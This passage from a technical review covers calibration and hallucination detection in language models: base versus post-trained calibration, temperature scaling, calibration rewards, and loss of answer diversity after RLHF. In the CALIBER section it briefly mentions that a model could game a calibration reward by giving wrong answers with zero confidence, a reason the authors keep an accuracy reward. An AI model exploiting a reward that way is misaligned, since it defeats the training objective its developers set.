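At $\tau = 0$ the change in loss is zero and its slope is $c - a$. If confidence exceeds accuracy, the slope is positive, so a slightly negative $\tau$ lowers the loss; if accuracy exceeds confidence, a slightly positive $\tau$ lowers it. The slope is zero only when the two are equal, and because the curve is convex, no other value of $\tau$ then does better than $\tau = 0$. With $c = 0.7$ and $a = 0.6$, the best choice is $\tau = -0.44$, which lowers the loss by 0.023, the same reduction as in the opening example.

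The equivalence holds for any model and any way of sorting answers into classes. Nakkiran and colleagues also prove an approximate version, in which a model is nearly calibrated exactly when these changes could lower its loss only slightly.

### From the theorem to real models

Nobody has proved that a real base model meets the theorem's condition. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining finds every improvement that is easy for the model to learn, because a developer minimising the loss would not leave such an improvement unused. Earlier work had proved a weaker result, that if small networks can represent a set of changes, minimising the loss over somewhat larger networks gives a model that those changes can't improve.

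Whether the reweighting is easy to learn is a separate problem. The model writes one token at a time, so it can't adjust the probability of a whole answer directly. To make "Paris" answers less likely, it has to start adjusting at the first token, before the city appears. The rule for doing so follows from the definition. The model multiplies the probability of each possible next token by

$$1 - g + g\,e^{\tau}$$

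and rescales the results to sum to one. Here $g$ is the chance that the answer will end up in the top class if that token comes next. Suppose the top class is Paris, with confidence 0.7, and $e^\tau$ is 0.64. The token "Paris" has $g = 1$ and its probability is multiplied by 0.64, while "Rome" has $g = 0$ and keeps its weight. "The" reveals nothing about the city, so $g$ stays at 0.7 and the factor is 0.75.

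Everything in this rule is easy to compute except $g$. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can carry out the reweighting once it has the values of $g$, so the model must be able to predict the meaning of its own answer before writing it. It doesn't need to predict which answer is correct. The proof shows that a network could do this computation, but training might still fail to produce one that does.

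The theory also applies only when the test questions resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A model can closely match the frequencies in its training text and still be overconfident on questions that the text often answers wrongly.

Nakkiran and colleagues derive three predictions from this. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. RLHF, DPO and RLVR may break the calibration, because they don't minimise cross-entropy loss. Reasoning before answering may also break it, because a model often can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it. Others had made similar predictions, and Nakkiran and colleagues aimed to explain them together and test them more thoroughly.

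### Tests on base models

The experiments tested Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA) and two of mathematical problems (GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2). The models were shown five solved examples and told to answer with a word or phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, written reasoning followed by an answer. Each model answered up to 10,000 questions from each dataset, 50 times each, at temperature 1. A separate language model extracted the short answer from full sentences and, for factual questions, also grouped answers with the same meaning. The combinations of model, dataset and answer style gave more than 650 evaluations.

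The usual measure of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts answers into $M$ groups by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\big|$$

where $n_m$ of the $N$ answers are in group $m$. If half the answers have a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.7, and the other half have 0.5 for both, the ECE is 0.10. Nakkiran and colleagues used a smoothed version that depends less on where the groups begin and end.

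Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. Answering in a sentence instead of a word made little difference. Calibration error also showed no correlation with accuracy, which was used as a stand-in for scale because developers often don't publish training details. In earlier results on multiple-choice questions, including those of Kadavath and colleagues, calibration did improve with size. A small model that knows little can still be well calibrated if it spreads its answers widely enough for its confidence to match its low accuracy.

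In a further experiment, Nakkiran and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly by training a small adapter, a set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed, to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from the question alone. They tested five Qwen2.5 base models with all three answer styles on GSM8K. The models were well calibrated where the adapter's predictions were accurate. Both the predictions and the calibration were poor when the models reasoned first, and when the smallest model answered in sentences. Training the adapter requires only the model's own samples, so a developer could in principle use it to predict whether a model is calibrated on questions without verified answers. However, the evidence covers only 15 combinations of model and answer style, all from one model family and one dataset.

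### What post-training changes

Many of the instruction-tuned models in the same tests were miscalibrated, usually towards overconfidence. These models differ in data and methods, so the broad comparison can't show which stage of training was responsible. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore compared the base model Mistral-7B-v0.1 with two versions of it, one with supervised fine-tuning alone and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The base and supervised models were fairly well calibrated, but the DPO model was much worse calibrated.

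The loss function can explain this. Suppose that a model can give one of two answers, and that on questions like this one the first is right 70% of the time. Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives the first answer. Its average cross-entropy loss is

$$-0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.7$. A loss like this, which is lowest when the model reports the true probability, is called *proper*. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, so it keeps the incentive to be calibrated. If training instead gives one point for each right answer, the average reward is $0.7q + 0.3(1-q)$, or $0.3 + 0.4q$. This keeps rising until $q = 1$, so the best policy is to give the first answer every time, although it is wrong in three cases out of ten.

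DPO doesn't use this reward, but its loss isn't a proper scoring rule for answer frequencies either. It fits how often people prefer one response to another, which can differ from how often an answer is right. Only the DPO stage separates the last two models in the lineage, so comparing them isolates its effect, but the evidence comes from only one 7-billion-parameter family.

The earlier study *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) instead found that instruction tuning damaged calibration significantly and that subsequent RLHF did little further harm. Differences in training data may partly explain the disagreement. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to match the frequencies in its examples, so narrow or synthetic examples may leave it miscalibrated on other questions. The same study found that poorly distributed synthetic data did more harm. A proper loss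 therefore does not ensure good calibration if the examples differ too much from users' questions.

The best-known evidence is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). They compare the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the options A, B, C and D on part of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, with how often those options were right. Before post-training, the points lay close to the diagonal that marks perfect calibration, but afterwards they departed from it significantly. The base and RLHF versions performed equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams OpenAI tested, so a general loss of ability is unlikely to explain the change. Each option is a single token, so the base model's result is a special case of the calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues later found for meanings. But the plots compare only the start and end of post-training, so they can't isolate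 the effect of RLHF.

Developers have mostly stopped publishing calibration plots. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They describe the check as an illustration, not a full survey. They also point to the chat format as another possible cause of overconfidence. Instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it.

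### Repairing calibration with temperature

Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested RLHF models tuned from their own base models. The tuned models looked badly miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 when computing the probabilities largely fixed this on three evaluations. The researchers warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature change can't fix.

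The table shows what the adjustment does to a choice between two options.

| Original probability of the favoured option | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at temperature 2.5 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

One temperature can repair several tasks if RLHF has sharpened the distribution in the same way everywhere. In the standard formulation, RLHF balances the reward $r(s)$ of an answer against a penalty for departing from the starting model $p_0$, and the ideal result is

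$$p(s \mid x) \propto p_0(s \mid x)\, e^{r(s)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If the reward rises in proportion to $\ln p_0(s \mid x)$, so that the answers the starting model already favoured earn the most, the result is $p_0$ raised to a power. That is exactly what a lower temperature does, and a higher one reverses it. If the reward depends on something else, such as whether an answer agrees with the user, no single temperature can restore the original probabilities.

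With two options, the repaired probabilities stay in the same order, so the AUROC can't change. With more than two, the order can change a little. If a question's two options have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, the top one falls to 0.54, but a top probability of 0.62 falls to 0.39 if three alternatives share the rest equally. The adjustment uses information about which answers are right only to choose a single number, so there is no reason to expect much better detection.

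Many answers can also have exactly the same score. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o Mini gave a probability of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o on 22.7%. After the researchers mapped the raw scores onto more realistic values, the average ECE was below 5% on most benchmarks, but no mapping can separate the right answers at 1.0 from the wrong ones.

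Still, adjusting the temperature doesn't always repair calibration well. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that when GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo stated their confidence as a probability in words, the stated probabilities were substantially better calibrated than the models' own probabilities, even after temperature scaling. Both are commercial models, so this result is compatible with Kadavath and colleagues' warning about heavier training, though no one outside OpenAI can compare how much training each model received.

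### When the model reasons before it answers

Written reasoning affects the two kinds of confidence in different ways, because sampling measures variation between complete runs and token probabilities describe only one.

Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were calibrated on mathematics when they answered immediately, but underconfident when they reasoned first. Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 40% of its runs and each of six wrong answers in 10%. In 50 runs, the right answer appears about 20 times and each wrong answer about 5 times, so the right answer wins the vote more than 99% of the time. If most questions follow this pattern, confidence is about 0.4, but the majority answer is right nearly 100% of the time. Wang and colleagues used the same pattern to explain why voting raised accuracy.

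This underconfidence applies to the answer chosen by vote, since a single run from this model is right 40% of the time, which matches the share. Whether a model is underconfident or overconfident varies by model and task. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned before answering were also underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct problems.

Token probabilities tend to err the other way, as in the earlier example of the bridge. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, measured the effect on multiple-choice questions. The table gives their results on MMLU and the science questions of ARC-Challenge, for direct answers and answers after step-by-step reasoning. AUROC here measures how well the probabilities of the answer options separate right answers from wrong ones.

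| Model and test | Accuracy | Fall in entropy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MMLU | 55% → 77% | 87% | 0.72 → 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, ARC | 67% → 88% | 93% | 0.78 → 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, MMLU | 81% → 92% | 54% | 0.80 → 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, ARC | 91% → 98% | 72% | 0.86 → 0.77 |

Reasoning made the models more accurate but made their remaining errors harder to detect. On ARC, the DeepSeek model tended to give wrong answers lower probabilities before reasoning, but afterwards it gave them about the same probabilities as answers in general. AUROC may have fallen partly because reasoning presumably corrects the easier errors and leaves the harder ones. Some of the accuracies look too high. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scores 92% on MMLU here, compared with the 86.4% that OpenAI reported for GPT-4, so the exact values need confirmation.

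In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a model answers that the Earth is closest to the Sun "during the summer", both with and without reasoning. The detector gives the direct answer a high risk score, but gives the same false answer only an average score after the model has written a few steps about the Earth's orbit. On free-text questions and summaries, methods that compare several samples were more robust to reasoning than methods based on the model's internal states or its judgement of its own answers. This would make sense if each sample contains its own reasoning, because the samples can still reach different conclusions.

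In models that answer questions about images, *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that the probability of the final answer rose as the reasoning went on, at almost the same rate for right and wrong answers. The more often the reasoning mentioned the answer, the higher its probability became. The rise therefore reflects the model's tendency to stick to what it has already written, not better evidence. An equal rise would harm calibration but not the ranking, as long as the scores stayed well separated. The ranking probably suffers when most probabilities get so close to 1 that tiny, irrelevant differences decide the order.

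The effect also differs between models. In *When Thinking Hurts* (2026), the entropy of the final answer had an AUROC of 0.492 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, no better than chance, but 0.716 for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. The entropy of the reasoning had a higher AUROC for both models (0.647 and 0.759, respectively), so the reasoning still showed some of the uncertainty missing from the answer. Developers can measure the entropy of the reasoning only if the provider returns its token probabilities.

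### Training a model to state its confidence

If rewarding correct answers damages calibration, one remedy is to add a reward based on a proper scoring rule, which gives the best average score when stated confidence matches accuracy. *Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR) has the model write a confidence $p$ after its answer and adds a reward based on the *Brier score*, the squared error $(p - c)^2$, where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If answers of a certain kind are right 70% of the time, the average squared error is lowest at $p = 0.7$, so overstating confidence lowers the average reward.

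Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, argue that a reasoning model needs two confidence estimates. The estimate before reasoning should be the chance that the model will solve the problem, and the estimate afterwards should be the chance that its particular answer is right. Their method asks for both in one response and trains them towards different targets. If the model solves a problem in five of eight attempts, the target for the first estimate is 5/8 in every attempt, while the target for the second is 1 in the five successful attempts and 0 in the other three. They also keep the reward for correct answers, because without it a model could earn the full calibration reward by giving wrong answers with zero confidence.

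On a set of mathematical problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way had an ECE 52.5% lower than the best single-confidence method, and its accuracy was within 2.1 points of the best. It also had the lowest ECE on two datasets that were not in the training data, TriviaQA and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Finlay and colleagues compared all the methods using the same starting model and training algorithm, so the difference comes from the confidence targets rather than other features of the original methods. The confidence before reasoning also addresses the problem with token probabilities, because it estimates success over all the reasoning the model might write. But the model has to learn to state this confidence, and the stated number can be wrong even when the samples show uncertainty.

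Changing the RLHF reward to improve calibration can lower ECE but make confidence worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) compares ordinary RLHF with versions that change the reward in this way. For one model answering with written reasoning, a version called PPO-C lowered ECE on all three test sets. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, fell on two of them, including one where ECE dropped from 0.086 to 0.018.

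### Rewarding agreement in meaning

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, train the samples themselves to carry the information, without asking for a stated confidence. They start from a gap in RLVR. A wrong answer earns nothing whether the model gives it once or every time, so training has no reason to prevent a model from repeating the same error. Their method, *calibration with semantic reward* (CSR), adds a reward for right answers that agree with the other samples and for wrong answers that don't. For one of the $K$ answers to a question, let $Q$ be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $\hat p$ be the share of the other answers that agree with it. The total reward is

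$$r = Q + \lambda\big[\,Q\hat p + (1-Q)(1-\hat p)\,\big]$$

where $\lambda$ rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. Suppose four of eight answers are right and the other four are all "Sydney". Each wrong answer agrees with three of the other seven, so the term in brackets is 4/7, or 0.57. If the four wrong answers named four different cities, it would be 1 for each. CSR therefore tries to turn repeated errors into varying ones, which resampling can detect.

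Yu and colleagues trained three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 10,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts, and tested them on HotpotQA and three other sets of short factual questions. For RLVR, CSR and the untrained models, they computed the semantic entropy of 16 samples and used $e^{-\text{SE}}$ as the confidence. For RLCR and Rewarding Doubt, which trains only the stated confidence, they used the number that the model wrote. The table shows average ECE, where lower is better, followed by average AUROC.

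| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.17 / 0.75 | 0.26 / 0.79 | 0.20 / 0.74 |
| RLVR | 0.19 / 0.77 | 0.26 / 0.78 | 0.21 / 0.75 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.20 / 0.78 | 0.12 / 0.76 | 0.13 / 0.80 |
| RLCR | 0.16 / 0.70 | 0.20 / 0.70 | 0.18 / 0.68 |
| CSR | 0.11 / 0.83 | 0.11 / 0.87 | 0.13 / 0.80 |

CSR was the only method that improved both ECE and AUROC on all three models. RLCR improved ECE on all three but worsened AUROC each time. Ordinary RLVR hardly changed the average ECE, but these models had already been post-trained, so the result can't show what RLVR would do to a well-calibrated base model. The comparison with stated confidence is somewhat uneven because the researchers scored CSR on 16 samples and the other two methods on a single answer.

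The ECE values also depend on the formula that converts samples into a confidence score. For the ten answers about Australia, $e^{-\text{SE}}$ is 0.41, while the majority share is 0.6. These results are therefore not comparable with Nakkiran and colleagues' calibration errors.

Yu and colleagues also tried other ways of computing confidence from the same samples, including a classifier fitted to each model using labelled answers. With this classifier, the Llama model had an ECE of 0.03 even without further training. A developer with labelled answers can therefore get good calibration without retraining the model. CSR left the ECE unchanged but improved the separation of right and wrong answers, raising the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.79.

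The separation comes with some loss of accuracy compared with RLVR. On HotpotQA, RLVR raised the Llama model's accuracy from 19% to 31%, while CSR raised it to 27%. The reward formula may be part of the reason. If one of eight answers is right and the seven wrong ones all differ, the right answer gets a reward of 1, because no other sample agrees with it, and each wrong answer gets $\lambda$. Late in training $\lambda$ exceeds 1, so on the hardest questions the wrong answers get a larger reward. When Yu and colleagues trained with the agreement reward alone, accuracy fell to about 3% within 2,000 examples. Averaged over all four datasets, though, CSR's accuracy stayed within two percentage points of RLVR's on each model.

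## Loss of variety among answers after RLHF

Besides causing overconfidence, preference training can damage output-level signals by concentrating a model's probability on one style and one answer, so that ten samples agree whether the answer is right or wrong. Researchers call this loss of variety *homogenisation*, *diversity collapse* or *mode collapse*.

RLHF can reduce the variety of answers by sharpening the starting model's distribution, which means raising the probabilities to a power and rescaling them to sum to 1. A temperature of 2.5 largely repaired the calibration of Kadavath and colleagues' models, which suggests that RLHF had raised their probabilities to a power of roughly 2.5. The table shows how different powers change the probabilities of the three Australian cities.

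| Power | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Chance that ten samples all say Canberra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.6% |
| 2.5 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 18% |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 73% |

The numbers would be the same if the most probable answer were Sydney, so this sharpening makes errors as repeatable as correct answers. Semantic entropy ignores wording by design, so a narrower style does it little harm, but a narrower range of answers makes it less reliable.

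### What unanimous samples do to a detector

When all the samples for a question fall into one cluster, semantic entropy is 0. On a set of such questions, right and wrong answers all get the same score, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

The effect on a whole dataset depends on which answers are unanimous. Let $w$ be the share of wrong answers whose samples form one cluster, $r$ the same share for right answers, and $a$ the AUROC on questions with several clusters. Then

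$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2}wr + (1-w)\,r + (1-w)(1-r)\,a$$

The first term counts the ties, and the second counts pairs in which only the right answer is unanimous, which the detector always ranks correctly. Pairs in which only the wrong answer is unanimous add nothing, because the detector always ranks them in the wrong order.

Unanimity among samples is useful evidence that an answer is right, as long as it is much more common among right answers than wrong ones. If 40% of both right and wrong answers are unanimous, the AUROC can't exceed 0.68, even if the rest are ranked perfectly. But if 70% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones are unanimous, the AUROC is 0.75 even if the rest are ranked randomly.

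### Measuring the single-cluster rate

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, measures the *single-cluster rate*, which is the share of questions on which all the sampled answers form one cluster. Computing it requires no labels. The main experiment used an instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B model on 790 questions from TruthfulQA. Liu sampled ten answers per question at temperature 1, each limited to 40 tokens. Two answers went into the same cluster if the Jaccard similarity of their letter pairs was at least 0.4.

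The single-cluster rate was 40%. On 50 of the questions, with five samples each, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.5 lowered the rate only from 62% to 38%.

Semantic entropy based on these clusters had an AUROC of 0.548 over all the questions. Mean token entropy was a weak signal, with an AUROC of 0.599 overall and 0.603 on the single-cluster questions. A small Llama model produced the labels, which matched TruthfulQA's reference answers 77% of the time in a check.

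The judge accepted about 55% of the answers, and semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.572 on questions with several clusters. With these results, the formula gives estimates of about 0.38 for $w$ (wrong answers) and 0.42 for $r$ (right answers). Unanimity was almost as common among wrong answers as among right ones, which explains the poor detection better than the overall unanimity rate of 40% does.

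To test whether tuning caused the unanimity, Liu compared base and tuned models on the first 200 questions.

| Model | Training | Single-cluster rate | Average clusters in ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-14B | instruction-tuned | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Mistral 7B | base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| Mistral 7B | supervised fine-tuning | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| Zephyr 7B (from Mistral) | the same, then DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 |
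| Llama 3.1 8B | base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| Tulu 3 8B (from Llama) | supervised fine-tuning | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| Tulu 3 8B (from Llama) | the same, then DPO and RLVR | 0.5% | 9.31 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | instruction-tuned | 5.5% | 7.27 |
| Mistral 7B | instruction-tuned | 1.0% | 7.87 |

Liu compressed both versions of Qwen to 4-bit weights in the same way, so compression can't explain the large change between them. But none of the other tuned models came near Qwen's rate.

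Liu blames DPO for the collapse, but the table gives only limited support for this. In the Mistral lineage, DPO increased the number of single-cluster questions from three to eight out of 200, but the average number of clusters fell by about as much during supervised fine-tuning as during DPO. In the Tulu lineage, the average fell during supervised fine-tuning, then rose again after DPO and RLVR. Qwen showed the largest effect, but its developers haven't published a version with supervised fine-tuning alone, so no one can run the same comparison on it.

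The variety of the base models' answers doesn't clearly help detection either. Ten samples form more than nine clusters on average, so nearly every question has close to the maximum entropy, which also gives a detector little basis for ranking questions.

### What the rate depends on

Letter pairs are a crude test of meaning. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" have a similarity of about 0.7, so Liu's rule would put them in one cluster. Comparing embeddings instead raised the single-cluster rate on the 790 questions from 40% to 79%. Using entailment models lowered the rate on the 200 questions from 28.5% to between 6 and 9%, although Liu calls letter pairs the most conservative of the measures. The entailment rates may be too low, because strict entailment can split answers that differ only in detail, as it did with the BSkyB dates.

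Two embedding models gave rates of 78% and 92% for Mistral 7B Instruct on the same 50 questions, but the correlation between their cluster counts was only 0.03. The models therefore did not agree on which questions produced varied answers, although Liu treats the two rates as independent confirmation. The preprint also contradicts itself about the effect of the similarity threshold. In one place, the rate based on letter pairs rises from 28% to 55% as the threshold goes from 0.3 to 0.5, which is impossible because a stricter threshold can't merge more answers. In another place, the rate falls as the threshold rises, as it should.

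The rate under letter pairs also fell as the token limit rose. On 50 questions, it was 32% with a limit of 40 tokens, 10% with 100 and 8% with 200. Part of this drop may be an artefact, since longer answers leave more room for differences in wording.

The choice of questions also makes the finding more likely. TruthfulQA targets misconceptions, which a model can repeat consistently with or without RLHF. Liu found a rate of 58% on WebQuestions, a set of ordinary factual questions, but only with embeddings. One of the WebQuestions items with unanimous answers was what language people speak in Cuba, and a model that has learned the answer should give it every time.

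Liu's conclusion that every sampling method is useless on single-cluster questions holds only for scores that depend solely on the clusters. Methods that measure similarity by degree can still tell such questions apart. A version of SelfCheckGPT that averages embedding similarities had an AUROC of 0.588 on the 790 questions, which was not statistically significantly different from that of token entropy. Better clustering did not help, as semantic entropy with entailment models had AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.51 on the 200 questions.

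On other datasets, semantic entropy works on tuned models. It had an average AUROC of 0.79 in the 2024 experiments of Farquhar and colleagues, where all six models were instruction-tuned. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports AUROCs for semantic entropy of 0.70 to 0.77 on Qwen3-8B and Baidu's ERNIE-21B-A3B. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) reports 0.66 to 0.78 for three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The result also depends on the task. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) reports 0.871 for a small model on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, where errors can come from slips that differ between runs.

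Liu advises developers to distrust sampling methods for any model and task where the single-cluster rate exceeds 5%. The formula shows that this rule is too strict, because a rate well above 5% does no harm if most of the unanimous answers are right. A developer with some labelled questions can measure $w$ and $r$ directly.

The comparison of the two Qwen models still shows that tuning can greatly reduce variety. Unanimous errors are also common enough to matter. Li and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B Instruct gave ten identical outputs for about 12% of its wrong answers on SQuAD. The 40% figure comes from one model, one set of questions and one clustering rule, so it is a poor guide to other systems.

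### Other evidence that tuning reduces variety

Independent studies confirm the loss of variety, though they measure it differently and don't test Liu's rate. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) traced the loss through 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, whose developers published a model after every training stage. For each prompt in 15 tasks, the three researchers sampled 16 outputs at temperature 0.6, removed any written reasoning and computed the average distance between the outputs' embeddings. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

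| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think version learned from the written reasoning of just two other models and lost most of its variety during that training. The Instruct version learned from a broader mix of sources, and DPO removed much more of its variety. Its supervised training started from the Think model, so its first figure reflects both the loss in that model and a partial recovery. According to Karouzos and colleagues, earlier studies had attributed the loss to DPO in storytelling, to the reward stage in creative tasks and to supervised fine-tuning in reasoning. The Olmo results suggest that the training data and the order of the stages matter at least as much as the method.

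The effect of reinforcement learning also varies. RL-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, kept nearly all of that model's variety. In the Instruct version, the RLVR stage removed 37% of the base model's variety on GSM8K, perhaps because the reward favoured one standard solution.

Some of the variety was lost because the model stopped giving certain wrong answers, which is an improvement. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only correct outputs. 38% of the drop in variety remained on MBPP, a set of programming problems, and 83% remained on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Hallucination detection depends most on how much the remaining wrong answers vary, which neither comparison isolates.

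Embedding distance also reflects tone and topic, so it can exaggerate how far the answers have converged. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, the Think version's outputs varied 78% less by this measure than the base model's, but an entailment model still found more contradiction than agreement among them. Liu's 79% rate comes from embeddings and may have the same problem.

A loss of variety is harder to explain as an improvement when accuracy does not rise. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on three multiple-choice tests. In all nine comparisons, the instruction-tuned version had lower entropy over the answer options. For Qwen on MMLU, entropy fell from 0.43 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, while accuracy stayed at about 72%.

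Proskurina and colleagues also sampled five written explanations for each chosen answer. The explanations shared more wording after tuning in all nine comparisons. On CommonsenseQA, the only dataset where they checked this, the difference remained when both versions of the model chose the same answer and the explanations had the same length. Because the comparisons measure wording, they show a narrower style but not necessarily narrower content.

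### Reading the logits when all samples agree

*Semantic Energy* is a detection method for questions on which clustering gives no information. It uses the logits because the softmax function discards their overall level when it converts them to probabilities. Logits of 10 and 5 for two tokens give probabilities of 0.993 and 0.007, and so do logits of 20 and 15. Ma and colleagues argue that the level is informative because logits tend to be higher on inputs that resemble the training data.

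The method samples several answers, clusters them by meaning and gives cluster $C$ the score

$$U(C) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in C}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} z_{i,t}$$

where $n$ is the number of samples, $T_i$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, and $z_{i,t}$ is the logit of the token at position $t$. A higher score means more uncertainty. If the average logit is 20, a cluster with all ten samples scores −20 and one with six of them scores −12. The score therefore reflects agreement when the samples differ, and the logits alone when they don't.

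The table shows results on TriviaQA and Chinese SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two columns cover only the questions on which every sample had the same meaning. Semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.5 on these questions.

| Model and dataset | Semantic entropy, all questions | Semantic Energy, all questions | Semantic Energy, unanimous questions | Unanimous answers that were wrong |
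|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese SimpleQA | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 44% |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 25% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, Chinese SimpleQA | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 23% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 14% |

The average AUROC on unanimous questions was 0.63, which is 0.13 above chance. (Liu reports about 0.565, apparently by treating the 13-point gain as relative.) This is useful but modest, and many unanimous errors would still go undetected. The main comparison is only with semantic entropy, so it doesn't show whether logits do better than ordinary token probabilities on these questions.

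Contrary to Liu's suggestion, token entropy from a single answer can't give the same ranking in general, because two sets of logits at different levels can have the same entropy. Token probabilities aren't always a reliable alternative either. In four separate measurements on Pishehvar and colleagues' synthetic arithmetic, an answer's average log-probability detected errors worse than chance.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the theory. The training loss depends only on probabilities, so adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the loss. The loss itself therefore doesn't make the level of the logits track a model's knowledge, and Ma and colleagues attribute the connection to side effects of how developers initialise and regularise the network. The method also needs the model's weights or a provider that returns raw logits, because logprobs don't preserve the level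 of the logits.

### Fine-tuning for varied answers

Another approach changes the model so that its errors vary more. Yu and colleagues' CSR method does this by rewarding wrong answers that disagree with each other. Li and colleagues instead train the model to vary its wording, without rewarding changes in meaning.

The supervised version pairs each question with several paraphrases of the correct answer. A language model writes the paraphrases one at a time, and a check discards any set that contains a contradiction. The DPO version trains the model to prefer a list of varied paraphrases to a list of near-identical ones. The hope is that the model will vary only the wording when it knows the answer, but will also vary the content when it doesn't. The content may vary in that case because different openings lead the model to different continuations when no answer is much more likely than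 the others.

Li and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They computed semantic entropy from nine samples at temperature 0.8. The table shows the average AUROC over the three models and three datasets (TriviaQA, SQuAD and NQ-Open), and the average accuracy on TriviaQA.

| Extra training | AUROC | Accuracy on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 65% |
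| Ordinary supervised fine-tuning | 0.74 | 55% |
| Supervised fine-tuning with varied answers | 0.75 | 58% |
| DPO with varied answers | 0.75 | 66% |
| Both varied methods | 0.76 | 58% |

Ordinary fine-tuning, with one reference answer per question, gave about half of the largest gain, so varied answers don't account for all of the improvement. This fine-tuning also lowered accuracy by ten points. Supervised training may create new errors that are easy to detect, which would raise the AUROC without making the old errors easier to detect. DPO with varied answers is the most convincing option because it raised the AUROC by 0.03 with no loss of accuracy on TriviaQA. But its benefit was uneven, and on SQuAD it slightly lowered the AUROC for Mistral. The accuracy figures are all consistent with 400 test questions per dataset, so small differences between results may be due to chance.

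The entropy distributions give more direct evidence that errors became easier to detect. Li and colleagues set the entropy cut-off so that 80% of right answers passed. After supervised fine-tuning with varied answers, the share of wrong answers that passed fell from 34% to 19% on NQ-Open and from 30% to 22% on SQuAD. They also report that samples from the fine-tuned model could be used to detect the original model's errors. A developer could therefore avoid the loss of accuracy by using the original model to answer and the fine-tuned one only to check.

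### Prompts that restore variety, and sampling from the base model

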